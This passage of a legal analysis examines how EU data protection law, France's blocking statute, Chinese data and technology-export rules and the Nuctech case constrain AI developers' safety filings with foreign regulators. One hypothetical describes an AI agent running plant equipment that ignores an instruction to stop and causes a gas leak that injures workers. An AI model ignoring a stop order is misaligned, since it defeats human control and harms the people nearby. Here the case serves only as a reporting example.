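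The officials who run the framework are less worried. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce the promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and that the Commission's assessment was continuing. Both have an obvious interest in the framework's survival, and being able to enforce the rules would not resolve the complaint that the FTC is no longer independent. Still, the adequacy decision remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it.

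This dispute matters little to a developer that files directly with an American regulator. The framework is a certification scheme for companies, so it gives no ground for sending personal data to a public agency in California. It matters more to a subsidiary that sends logs to a certified American parent. If the Court annulled the framework, the subsidiary could use standard contractual clauses instead, but it would have to assess American law itself, and a judgment that criticised US surveillance would make a favourable assessment harder to justify.

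### Logs with names replaced by codes

Developers often replace account names with codes before they share a log, a step known in the GDPR as pseudonymisation. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice decided EDPS v SRB, which mainly concerned whether pseudonymised data is still personal data.

The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking the codes to the names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court ruled that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people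 behind it, so it is not personal data for everyone in all cases (Court of Justice of the EU, press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025).

Under the full judgment, as published by Lexploria, a recipient can treat coded data as non-personal only if it can neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources. The data normally remains personal for the organisation that holds the key. If the recipient passes the data on to somebody who could identify the people, it is also personal for that transfer.

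A regulator will find these conditions harder to meet than Deloitte did. It may have legal powers to demand the key or to make an internet provider reveal who used an account. The Court has long treated a lawful way of obtaining such information as a reason to regard people as identifiable. The conversations can also identify people without any key. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a CV has usually pasted in a name, an address and an employment history, and these stay in the conversation even if the account name is replaced with "User 4417".

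The judgment does not clearly decide whether Chapter V applies when a developer sends data that is personal for the developer but anonymous for a foreign recipient. Arguably no personal data arrives abroad, but the developer still holds the key, and the EDPB's two-step test starts with the sender. A cautious developer will treat a coded log as personal data when sending it abroad, and regard the codes as a safeguard that helps it pass the legitimate interests balancing test.

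Pseudonymising personal data does not remove the duty to tell users who may receive it, because the EU Court of Justice assesses that duty from the developer's position when it collects the data. The GDPR makes an exception for public authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry under EU or member state law. The exception covers the AI Office when it investigates an incident but not a California agency, so a developer that expects to send personal data to such an agency should say so in its privacy notice.

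Legislators may still change these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider "Digital Omnibus", separate from the one that amended the AI Act. It would have written into the GDPR that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The member states opposed this. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, their negotiating position kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU announced the position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and on 17 November Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. For now, developers have to work with the existing definition and the Court's reading of it.

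### Cloud data and French business information

Removing every personal detail takes a document outside the GDPR, but two other laws can still restrict its journey to a foreign authority.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers of "data processing services", essentially cloud services, to protect non-personal data held in the EU. They must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining it where access would conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secret law. As under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order has force only if it rests on an international agreement. Without such an agreement, a provider facing a conflict may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and lets a court review the provider's objections and consider the interests that European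 law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum and must normally tell the customer first.

If an American agency orders a cloud company in Frankfurt to produce a developer's test results, Article 32 applies to the cloud company. The article probably doesn't apply if the agency asks the developer for the same results, because the developer is disclosing its own files and not a customer's. A developer that stores customers' files or their customised models may itself count as a provider for that material. Article 32 restricts disclosure only where it would break European law.

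France's blocking statute, Law 68-678 of 1968, covers many more companies. Lawmakers extended it in 1980, largely in response to American litigation. Article 1 forbids people and companies with specified links to France to give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to seek or disclose the same kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if disclosure would not harm France. Both prohibitions are subject to treaties, and Article 1 bis is also subject to other laws in force. The penalties are up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

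A company that receives a foreign request for such information must report it to the French economy ministry's economic security service (SISSE). Since 2022, SISSE has had one month from receiving a complete file to give an opinion on whether the statute applies. The opinion helps a company show a foreign authority that its objection is serious, but it is not a licence.

French courts have rarely enforced the law. The well-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information for an American case. A developer could reasonably regard the risk of prosecution as low, but its managers might still be unwilling to take it. The law should not affect answers to the AI Office, because France cannot use a national law to block a duty under the AI Act.

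### A Paris developer reports to California

Suppose a Paris developer is subject to California's SB 53. A French chemical company uses the developer's model as an agent to run equipment at a plant near Lyon. The agent ignores an instruction to stop, and a gas leak injures three workers. SB 53 treats a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so the developer has 15 days to report it. An employee of the developer drafts the report and attaches 40 conversations between the plant's engineers and the model.

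| Material | Can it go to California? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, model version, technical sequence of events, repairs | As it is | It describes the model, not a person |
| Why the incident qualifies | As it is | "Loss of control causing bodily injury" identifies nobody |
| Details of the injuries | Anonymise by leaving out the plant's name and the diagnoses | Local newspapers may have named the workers, so the details would be health data about them |
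| Name of the employee who files the report | Replace with a job title and a shared email address | Even a work contact is personal data |
| Prompts that show what went wrong | Anonymise, preferably by summarising them | Job titles, shift times and writing style can identify an engineer |
| All 40 conversations, with codes for names | Needs another legal ground | The developer or its customer can still identify the engineers |
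| Identity of an engineer suspected of sabotage | Needs another legal ground, and should normally go through the French authorities | It may be data about a criminal offence |

California requires only a short factual report, so the 40 conversations are unnecessary, and the developer could hardly justify sending them as a legitimate interest. They also come from a customer's use of the model, so the developer would need instructions from that customer, the chemical company, to send them. If the developer removes the attachment and describes the injuries in general terms, the report complies with both laws and can be sent on time.

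The blocking statute probably does not prohibit this first report. The developer is not supplying evidence for proceedings, and a short account of a software failure is unlikely to harm France's essential interests, though it could if the plant makes explosives for the French army.

If California's attorney general investigated whether the developer ignored earlier warnings and demanded the conversations, Article 48 would apply because the demand is an official request. The developer could start by offering a summary or a fully anonymised set. If the attorney general showed why the original wording of five conversations mattered, the developer could rely on legitimate interests for the first step and on the defence of legal claims for the second, provided that the chemical company agreed. The developer would have a decent case, because the transfer would happen once, concern a few people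 and form part of an actual proceeding. Transferring all 40 conversations, or those of other customers, would be much harder to defend.

At this stage the French statute is the bigger obstacle. The conversations contain technical and industrial information, and the attorney general wants them as evidence. Article 1 bis therefore applies, even if the engineers are anonymised, unless a treaty or another law permits the disclosure. The developer would have to report the demand to SISSE and would probably ask the attorney general to allow more time or to make the request through official channels.

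The AI Office would receive much more information about the same accident, because the root cause analysis under the Code covers the relevant prompts and replies. The developer would still remove the engineers' names and the workers' diagnoses unless the AI Office needed them.

### How often the GDPR prevents a filing

The GDPR does not seem to have stopped a frontier developer from making a required safety filing in any public case. The contents of the filings suggest that such cases should be rare, since California and New York ask for short descriptions and most of what the AI Office receives is about models rather than people. The GDPR usually affects the form of these filings, so a developer may need to remove names or summarize a conversation instead of including it. A developer that refuses to file at all because of the GDPR is almost certainly wrong.

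The GDPR is most likely to prevent disclosure when an authority outside the EEA asks for users' identities or for large numbers of their conversations on a regular basis. An American authority can sometimes get a limited set of conversations through the exception for legal claims. A Chinese authority could in principle use the same exception, but the developer would have more trouble showing that users' interests did not outweigh its own, since officials could use the conversations for purposes unrelated to AI safety. The Chinese government could not easily object to such restrictions in principle, because it restricts similar disclosures itself.

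Changing the form of the data can still deprive a regulator of useful information. If each developer removes account details before reporting, officials in California cannot tell whether the same person misused one company's model last week and another's today. They would have to ask European police, which can take months.

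## China's approval rules for data and technology leaving the country

China's Data Security Law requires anyone in China to get official permission before giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body, even if the data is harmless. This is much broader than US and EU rules, which restrict particular kinds of content, so most of a safety filing can be shared freely. Other Chinese rules restrict personal information, state secrets and advanced technology, so a single incident report could need approval from several authorities.

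| Rule | What triggers it | Who approves | Time limit for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving any data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | A "competent authority" that the law doesn't name | None |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | The same | None |
| Data Security Law, Article 31 | Sending "important data" to anyone abroad | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | 45 working days after accepting the application, with extensions |
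| State Secrets Law, Article 28 | Taking or sending state secrets abroad | The government department responsible for the subject | None fixed in the law |
| Technology export catalogue | Transferring restricted technology abroad | Provincial commerce departments, with the science authorities | 30 working days for a first approval, then 15 for the licence |

### Whether the AI Office is a "law enforcement" body

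Article 36 of the Data Security Law has applied since September 2021, and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats its rule for personal information. Neither law defines "judicial or law enforcement" bodies, but the Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly includes the work of administrative regulators, such as market inspectors who can fine a shop. The AI Office, though not a court or police force, therefore probably counts when it sends a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act, because the Commission can impose fines for a misleading answer. The scanner maker Nuctech took a similar view in 2024, when it cited Article 36 in its challenge to a Commission request for employees' emails.

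Voluntary filings are harder to classify. A developer that sends a Model Report under the Code of Practice is not answering an investigation, but Article 36 restricts providing data to the foreign body whether or not that body demanded it. Read literally, the article would require a developer in Hangzhou to get approval before emailing regulators in Brussels a paper it had already published. Chinese officials are unlikely to want to review such emails, but the text contains no exception for published papers.

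It is also unclear where to apply. According to Freshfields' *Strategic risk spotlight on EU-China investigations* (2024), Chinese law did not identify the approving authority, and the government had issued no official guidance on the procedure. Some companies had obtained approval, mainly from the Ministry of Justice, after delays and confusion. Others could not get the authorities to accept an application. This left them worse off than a refusal would have, because they had no decision to show a foreign regulator. The Ministry of Justice is a natural choice for a foreign court's request for evidence, but a request about AI safety might belong with the CAC or the industry ministry.

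A company that breaches Article 36 faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. These fines are much smaller than the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. But in serious cases the Chinese authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence, which would worry a developer with most of its staff and customers in China far more than the fines.

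Articles 36 and 41 apply to data stored in China, regardless of whose data it is. If a Chinese developer keeps European users' conversations on a server in Frankfurt, neither article applies to them, but both apply if it copies them to Hangzhou. According to its privacy policy in early 2025, DeepSeek stored users' data in China, so an EU authority could have needed Chinese approval to obtain Europeans' conversations with its chatbot.

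Personal information must also satisfy China's ordinary transfer rules, which apply regardless of the recipient. Depending on the amount and sensitivity of the information, a company needs a CAC security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. Since March 2024 the CAC has exempted information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and then sends abroad, as long as the company adds no personal information or important data from China. A log of European conversations could qualify. But the exemption does not mention Article 41, so a developer may still need approval under that article to send the log to a foreign authority.

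### Important data and state secrets

Article 31 of the Data Security Law covers "important data", which Chinese rules define as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Although this definition could cover much of what an AI developer holds, since March 2024 companies have had to treat data as important for export purposes only if an authority has notified them or published a description that covers it. Most model documentation is therefore probably outside Article 31. Training data from an electricity grid or a mapping agency is more likely to qualify, and if it does, a developer would need a CAC assessment before sending samples to regulators in Brussels.

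Chinese developers, like American ones, are most likely to acquire state secrets through government work. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defence and diplomacy, and the national secrecy administration can add other matters. The revision also protects "work secrets", government information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A developer that adapted its model for a ministry might hold both kinds of secret. If it is unsure whether information is a state secret, it can ask the secrecy administration to decide. Guessing wrong is dangerous because unlawfully giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison.

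### The technology catalogue and its October 2026 additions

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they may export only with a licence. Companies may freely export technology that is not in the catalogue. To export restricted technology, a company first needs approval in principle, which officials give after reviewing the trade and technical aspects. The company may sign a contract with the foreign recipient and apply for the licence only after it has this approval.

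China's technology export regulations define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A compulsory filing with a foreign regulator is none of these in the usual sense, so a developer could argue that the filing needs no licence. A dispute over source code, described below, suggests that officials would reject that argument.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them related to AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters (商务部, 2026). Comments closed on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. Giving documents to a regulator does not appear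 to require registration, though the ministry can extend the duty to other cases by notice.

Registration is much lighter than a licence. Companies report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, and they decide for themselves whether they must register. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, so both finished within six days of the announcement.

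The draft's main effect on large models would be to restrict the export of those with more than two trillion parameters (individual weights), according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网). At least one Chinese model is already larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

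China has proposed an outright export ban on some AI technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

The draft reaches some of the material that regulators want more clearly than the rest:

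- **Weights** are within it. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an interview for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson who said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export. A developer cannot do that without sending the weights. Companies that use their own cloud servers abroad can get an automatic licence.
- **Source code** is very likely within it where the code embodies a listed technology. The ministries treated code this way under the existing catalogue in 2021.
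- **Training methods** are less certain. A catalogue of technologies would naturally include know-how, and the spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. But the spokesperson's examples all concerned ways of offering a model abroad, not written descriptions of how a developer trained it.

Under the draft, access through an API, a website or an app is not an export of the model. The ministry's position resembles the usual American one, and it would let the AI Office query a large Chinese model remotely without a technology licence. The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Future open releases would need an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as a company applies.

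Test results on dangerous capabilities could be harder to send abroad than the models themselves. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of some pathogen technology, according to the ministry's answers in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), published by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). A developer that recorded how its model wrote working malware might therefore be unable to get a licence to export the transcript, though the test score alone should be easier to send.

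### A source-code inspection that the ministries refused

The catalogue has already stopped one foreign inspection of an AI company's code, in a private dispute between two competitors. *中国数据主权里程碑式案件* (冯 and 高, 2026), written for the business outlet Yicai, describes the case without naming either company. It relies mostly on the Chinese company's lawyers, so the American company's reasons may be stronger than they appear.

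Both companies make software for robotic process automation, which does routine office work by imitating a person's clicks and keystrokes. In May 2020 the American company accused its Chinese competitor, then three years old, of copying its code, and sent a draft lawsuit claiming $268 million. The Chinese company wanted to get on with expanding, and the two signed a settlement on 14 July.

The American company promised not to sue. In return, the Chinese company agreed to delete any similar code within 30 days. It also agreed to electronically send an outside reviewer the source code of all its automation products, up to once a year for three years. A single arbitrator in New York would decide any dispute.

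On 28 August, about six weeks later, the Chinese ministries added two AI technologies, interactive interfaces and automated exam marking, to the restricted part of the catalogue. The new entries covered the Chinese company's core technology. Its lawyers told the American side this in October, and in November the company applied for an export licence, explaining what the code was for. By December the American company had begun arbitration because the code had not arrived. The Chinese company met government experts that month and supplied more documents about the arbitration. On 4 January 2021 the authorities refused the licence in writing.

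The Chinese company then offered to let the American company and the reviewer examine the code in China. The American company objected that its competitor had applied for the licence in bad faith, to create an obstacle. It also argued that the review needed no Chinese approval because it was a disclosure of evidence, not a commercial transaction.

The arbitrator agreed with the American company and rejected inspection in China, and in May 2021 also barred anyone from transferring the American company's own source code to China. The Chinese company considered this a double standard. The complaint has some merit, although only the Chinese company had promised to submit its code. In May 2023 the arbitrator ruled that the Chinese company had broken the settlement and ordered it to pay $70 million plus 9% annual interest.

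A federal court in New York confirmed the result, and in January 2025 the American company asked a Chinese court to enforce it. Under the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 parties, courts normally enforce foreign arbitration awards but can refuse if enforcement would violate their country's public policy. Chinese courts read that exception narrowly. A lower court that wants to refuse must first refer the case to higher courts, up to the Supreme People's Court.

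At the first hearing, the Chinese company's lawyers argued that enforcing the award would let one American arbitrator overrule China's export authorities. The American company immediately dropped its demand for the code and asked only for damages. The lawyers replied that the court could not separate the two, because the damages depended on the finding that withholding the code was a breach.

On 15 October 2026, the day before the ministries announced their new AI restrictions, the court refused to enforce any part of the awards. It found that the arbitrator had known of the Chinese rules but still required the technical data, which effectively negated the ministries' decision and made the awards contrary to public policy. The ruling protects the company's assets in China, but the American company can still try to collect in New York or in other countries that belong to the Convention.

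### What the dispute means for regulators

This was a private contract arbitration, and the court did not decide what a Chinese company may tell a foreign regulator. The American company needed a Chinese court to reach its competitor's assets in China. But the Commission acts under EU law and could collect a fine from a developer's bank accounts or customers in Europe, whatever a Chinese judge thought about public policy.

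The ministries' role is more relevant, because they processed the disclosure as a technology export even though the reviewer was not buying or licensing the code. A developer might argue that the AI Office is checking compliance, not engaging in commerce, as the American company argued about the review. The dispute suggests that Chinese authorities would not accept this argument. This evidence is limited because the company itself applied for a licence, and the ministries may never have considered whether it needed one.

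The Chinese company's promise was lawful when it signed, but six weeks later the company needed permission to keep it. Developers that sign the Code of Practice could face the same problem, because they commit to sending documents for as long as their model is on the EU market, and the ministries could add a technology to the catalogue at any time during that period.

The ministries might still be more lenient with a safety regulator than with a competitor's reviewer. In October 2026 the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. The ministry offers automatic licences for joint research using foreign resources and for taking part in international standard-setting. Filings with foreign regulators would be a natural addition to these categories, but the spokesperson did not mention them.

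### A Chinese developer in the EU

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has published the weights of a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and also sells access to it in Europe through an API. The model has systemic risk, so the AI Act's documentation duty applies despite the open release.

| Material the AI Office might want | Chinese approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None | The AI Office can download them itself |
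| Use of the model through the API | Probably none | The draft catalogue excludes API access |
| Unpublished description of the training method | Probably Article 36, and perhaps a licence | The developer stores it in China, and it may contain restricted know-how |
| Training code, or an unpublished version of the model without safeguards | Article 36 and probably a licence | Both may be restricted technology |
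| Records and samples of training data | Article 36, with Article 41 for personal information and a CAC assessment for important data | Each rule applies separately |
| Detailed results of malware tests | Possibly unobtainable | The draft would ban exports of the technology |
| European users' conversations, on a server in Frankfurt | None | The developer does not store them in China |
| The same conversations, on a server in Hangzhou | Articles 36 and 41 | Storage in China triggers both |

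The AI Office's experts could use the published weights to run the model on their own machines, retrain it to remove its safeguards and measure its internal activity, without asking the developer for anything. This is more access than they have to most closed American models. But the weights do not show which books or websites the developer used for training, which tests the model failed before release, or what happened on the developer's servers during an incident. The AI Office would need unpublished records to learn this, and those are the documents most likely to fall under Chinese approval rules.

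Article 54 of the AI Act may cause copies of some of these records to leave China before anyone requests them. It requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation available to the AI Office. The representative is not a law enforcement body, so the developer does not need approval under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law to send the copy, though it may need a technology licence or a CAC assessment. If the AI Office later requests the documentation from the representative, it is requesting a copy that is no longer stored in China. Linklaters' *Data Tug-of-War* makes the general point that data can be in two places at once, and advises companies to check whether a copy already exists outside mainland China.

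Chinese officials might object that the developer was using the representative to get around Article 36. The developer would have a good answer, because the AI Act requires the representative to keep a copy of the standard documentation whether or not an investigation is under way. That answer would not cover training logs that the developer sent to Europe just after receiving a request.

A developer would have little time to complete any of these procedures before an incident report was due. If someone stole an unpublished version of the model from the Hangzhou servers, a signatory to the Code would have five days to submit a first report. The two stages of a technology licence can take 45 working days, and Article 36 sets no deadline for approval. The developer might be able to write a short first report from information its European staff already held, but the root cause analysis would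 depend on server records in China.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It did not claim that Chinese law prevented it from answering. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

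Less is public about the AI Office's dealings with Chinese companies. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. Chinese companies may have been among the unnamed recipients of the security questions in August 2026. Developers that have not signed the Code do not send the AI Office regular Model Reports under it, so the office depends more on formal requests. Formal requests are also the kind that Chinese authorities are most likely to regard as law enforcement under Article 36.

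## Whether a foreign prohibition excuses a refusal

Foreign law may prohibit a developer from complying with a formal request from the AI Office, for example because the US has refused an export licence or China has not given a required approval. The EU AI Act does not state whether such a prohibition excuses a refusal, and no court appears to have decided the question for an AI company. The closest precedent involves Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer of security scanners. Its European subsidiaries told the EU courts that Chinese law prevented them from giving the Commission their employees' emails.

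### The demand for mailboxes in China

The Commission was investigating Nuctech under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law against foreign state support that distorts competition in the EU. In April 2024 it carried out its first unannounced inspection under the regulation, spending four days at the offices of Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. Officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the parent company kept those emails on its servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and later gave them until 27 May to produce the contents.

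Two days after that deadline, the subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and the demands that followed it. The Official Journal's *Case T-284/24* (2024) lists their five grounds, including that the Commission had no power to demand information from a Nuctech company outside the EU and that compliance would force the group to break Chinese law, including criminal law. The subsidiaries cited Chinese rules on data and state secrets that a Chinese AI developer would also have to consider.

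Annulment cases take years, so the subsidiaries also asked the General Court's president to suspend the demands in the meantime. He refused on 12 August 2024 in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission*.

### The president's reasoning

The president began with established competition law, under which the EU can regulate conduct anywhere in the world that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. He concluded that the Commission must also be able to request information from companies outside the EU. Otherwise it could not investigate them effectively, and companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad.

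That conclusion is open to challenge. Batchelor, Junck and colleagues point out in *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* that international law has traditionally given states more freedom to regulate conduct abroad than to enforce their laws there. The Nuctech demand fell between the two, because no Commission official entered China but a company in Warsaw had to fetch data from there or risk a fine.

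The president held that the validity of the Commission's decision depended on EU law, not Chinese law. The decision might still be open to question if it infringed international law, but the subsidiaries had not shown that it did. He added that a company that chooses to do business in the EU cannot "in principle" use another country's rules to resist EU law.

The president also found large gaps in the subsidiaries' evidence. They had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes from laptops in Europe, or why Chinese law applied to them and not only to their parent. They had not shown that any mailbox contained state secrets or, most importantly, that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission. The Chinese rules they cited prohibited only unauthorised disclosure, so he could not conclude that the Commission was forcing anyone to commit a crime. The subsidiaries also had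 not suggested another way to provide the information.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* infers that Nuctech could have resisted only if it had asked for permission and been refused. This goes further than the order, though it would help a developer whose licence application had been rejected. The president treated the missing application as a reason the threatened harm was unproven, but he never wrote that a refusal would have been enough. He did consider what would follow if the risks under foreign law "exceptionally" had to be weighed against the need to enforce EU law, which leaves a small opening for a company with better evidence.

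### What the EU courts have left open

A judge who rules on whether to suspend a measure does not decide whether it is lawful. The applicant must show that its case is at least arguable and that it urgently needs protection from serious, irreparable harm. The president ruled on written submissions alone. He rejected the argument about Chinese law partly because the subsidiaries had made it in an "extremely laconic manner", and he stated that his order did not prejudge the main case. Batchelor and colleagues classify his remarks on the Commission's reach as obiter (not necessary to the result), because the lack of urgency was enough to dismiss the application.

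Nuctech lost its appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, the Court of Justice examined only urgency. It regarded Chinese fines as financial harm, which a court can compensate later, and found too little evidence about business suspensions or criminal penalties. The EU's highest court has therefore not ruled on whether the Commission can demand data from China or whether Chinese law excuses a refusal.

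The main case reached a hearing on 14 April 2026 before an enlarged panel of judges. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by Nuctech's own lawyers, says that Nuctech had archived the 21 mailboxes in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation. Much of the argument concerned a phrase in the regulation that limits inspectors to information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Crofts's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* (2026) reports that the judges asked whether a company could undermine enforcement by how it organised its IT system. Nuctech also told them that EU officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress". It therefore seems to have given the Commission at least some of the data, despite the legal risk in China.

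The General Court had not ruled when Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* was published on 15 June 2026, and it appears not to have ruled since.

### China's orders against cooperation

The day before the hearing, China adopted a regulation that lets the government forbid cooperation with particular foreign measures. It is a blocking rule, a law or order that forbids people to comply with a foreign government's demand. The EU has had a blocking rule against certain American sanctions since 1996, so it can't easily object to such rules in principle.

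Article 6 of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), as reproduced from Xinhua, sets out the procedure. The Ministry of Justice and other agencies consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organisations. If they find the measure improper, the ministry may announce this publicly, after which nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. A Chinese citizen or organisation that genuinely needs to comply can apply for permission, which the authorities may grant within a specified scope.

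The ministry first used this power on 15 May 2026, against the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) translates the order and accompanying statements. The ministry accused the Commission of violating international law by demanding broad and unnecessary information located in China, and of using the subsidies regulation selectively against Chinese companies. The Ministry of Commerce added that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate. Both ministries threatened further action if the EU did not change course.

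The Commission argues that it must be able to investigate every company active in the EU, whoever controls it, and the General Court's president accepted this for the purposes of his order. If the Commission could not obtain data stored abroad, companies with foreign parents would have an advantage over European rivals, which have to give it access to their files. This is a strong argument for some access to foreign records, but it does not show that every request was proportionate. The Chinese complaint about excessive demands is difficult to assess because neither ministry said in its statement which information it considers unnecessary.

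The order does not name the people it binds or limit its territory. Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) therefore reads it as aimed mainly at third parties whose help the Commission needs. Banks are one example. Penalties for disobeying the order can include fines and restrictions on trade, on sending data abroad and on entering or leaving China, according to Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues' *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026). Chinese parties harmed by the foreign measure can also sue for damages in Chinese courts.

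Nuctech can now point to a specific government prohibition, which it could not do in 2024, but this may help it less than it appears to. The president noted that the lawfulness of the Commission's decision depends on the facts known when the Commission adopted it, which was two years before the order. EU judges could also ask whether Nuctech had applied for permission under Article 6, just as the president asked about the earlier approvals. Article 6 also lets companies propose that the ministry examine a foreign measure, and a court might hesitate to excuse a company that could have requested the prohibition.

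China issued a second order on 19 August, according to Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy for about $2.5 billion, and the Commission was investigating whether subsidies had helped fund the bid. The state newspaper China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities again objected to demands for information that they considered extensive and unnecessary, this time about activities within China.

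The next day, Reuters' *Chinese e-commerce giant JD.com offers EU remedies in Ceconomy takeover probe* reported, citing an EU filing, that JD.com had offered concessions to get the deal approved. In September the Commission passed on other companies' criticism of that offer, according to Reuters. The Chinese order may have restricted what JD.com could tell the Commission, but it did not end the negotiations. A company that needs the Commission's approval has a strong reason to continue negotiating.

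No Chinese order appears to target a request under the AI Act. Article 6 would allow one, and doing business in Europe would not rule it out, since Nuctech also sold its scanners there.

### How far the precedent applies to AI developers

The AI Office could use much of the president's reasoning. A developer that sells a model in Europe has chosen to enter the market, and what the model can do affects people there. If keeping records abroad excused a refusal, nearly every frontier developer could refuse. Simmons & Simmons expect the final Nuctech judgment to influence the Commission's investigations in other fields, possibly including AI.

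The AI Office would also avoid one of the main difficulties the Commission faced with Nuctech, whose subsidiaries could argue that the emails belonged to another company and that they could not access them. An Article 91 request goes to the model's provider, which normally wrote the documents and controls them.

In other respects an American developer would have a better case than Nuctech. The president emphasised that employees used the mailboxes for their daily work in the EU. A transcript of a biology test in San Francisco has a looser connection to Europe, which is that the model is sold there. The connection is looser still if the developer never released the model it tested.

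The US and Chinese laws also differ. China's rule depends on where a company stores its data, so EU judges may suspect that a company could escape investigation by moving its files. US export controls don't raise that suspicion because they depend on content. The EU controls exports of much of the same biological technology, so the Commission could hardly dismiss the American rules as an attempt to obstruct it. A US developer can also apply to a known agency and expect a written answer, which is not always possible in China. A sweeping order like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would be harder to defend in an EU court, because it kept even allied governments' testers away from the models.

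The consequences of withholding information also vary. If a company does not cooperate in a subsidy case, the Commission can decide it on the "facts available", which may leave the company worse off. It has taken the same approach in trade cases when Chinese banks refused to provide loan records, citing confidentiality rules. The General Court supported this approach in 2023, according to Geopolitechs. The AI Act has no such clause, but developers are expected to demonstrate compliance, so a missing test result could still count against them.

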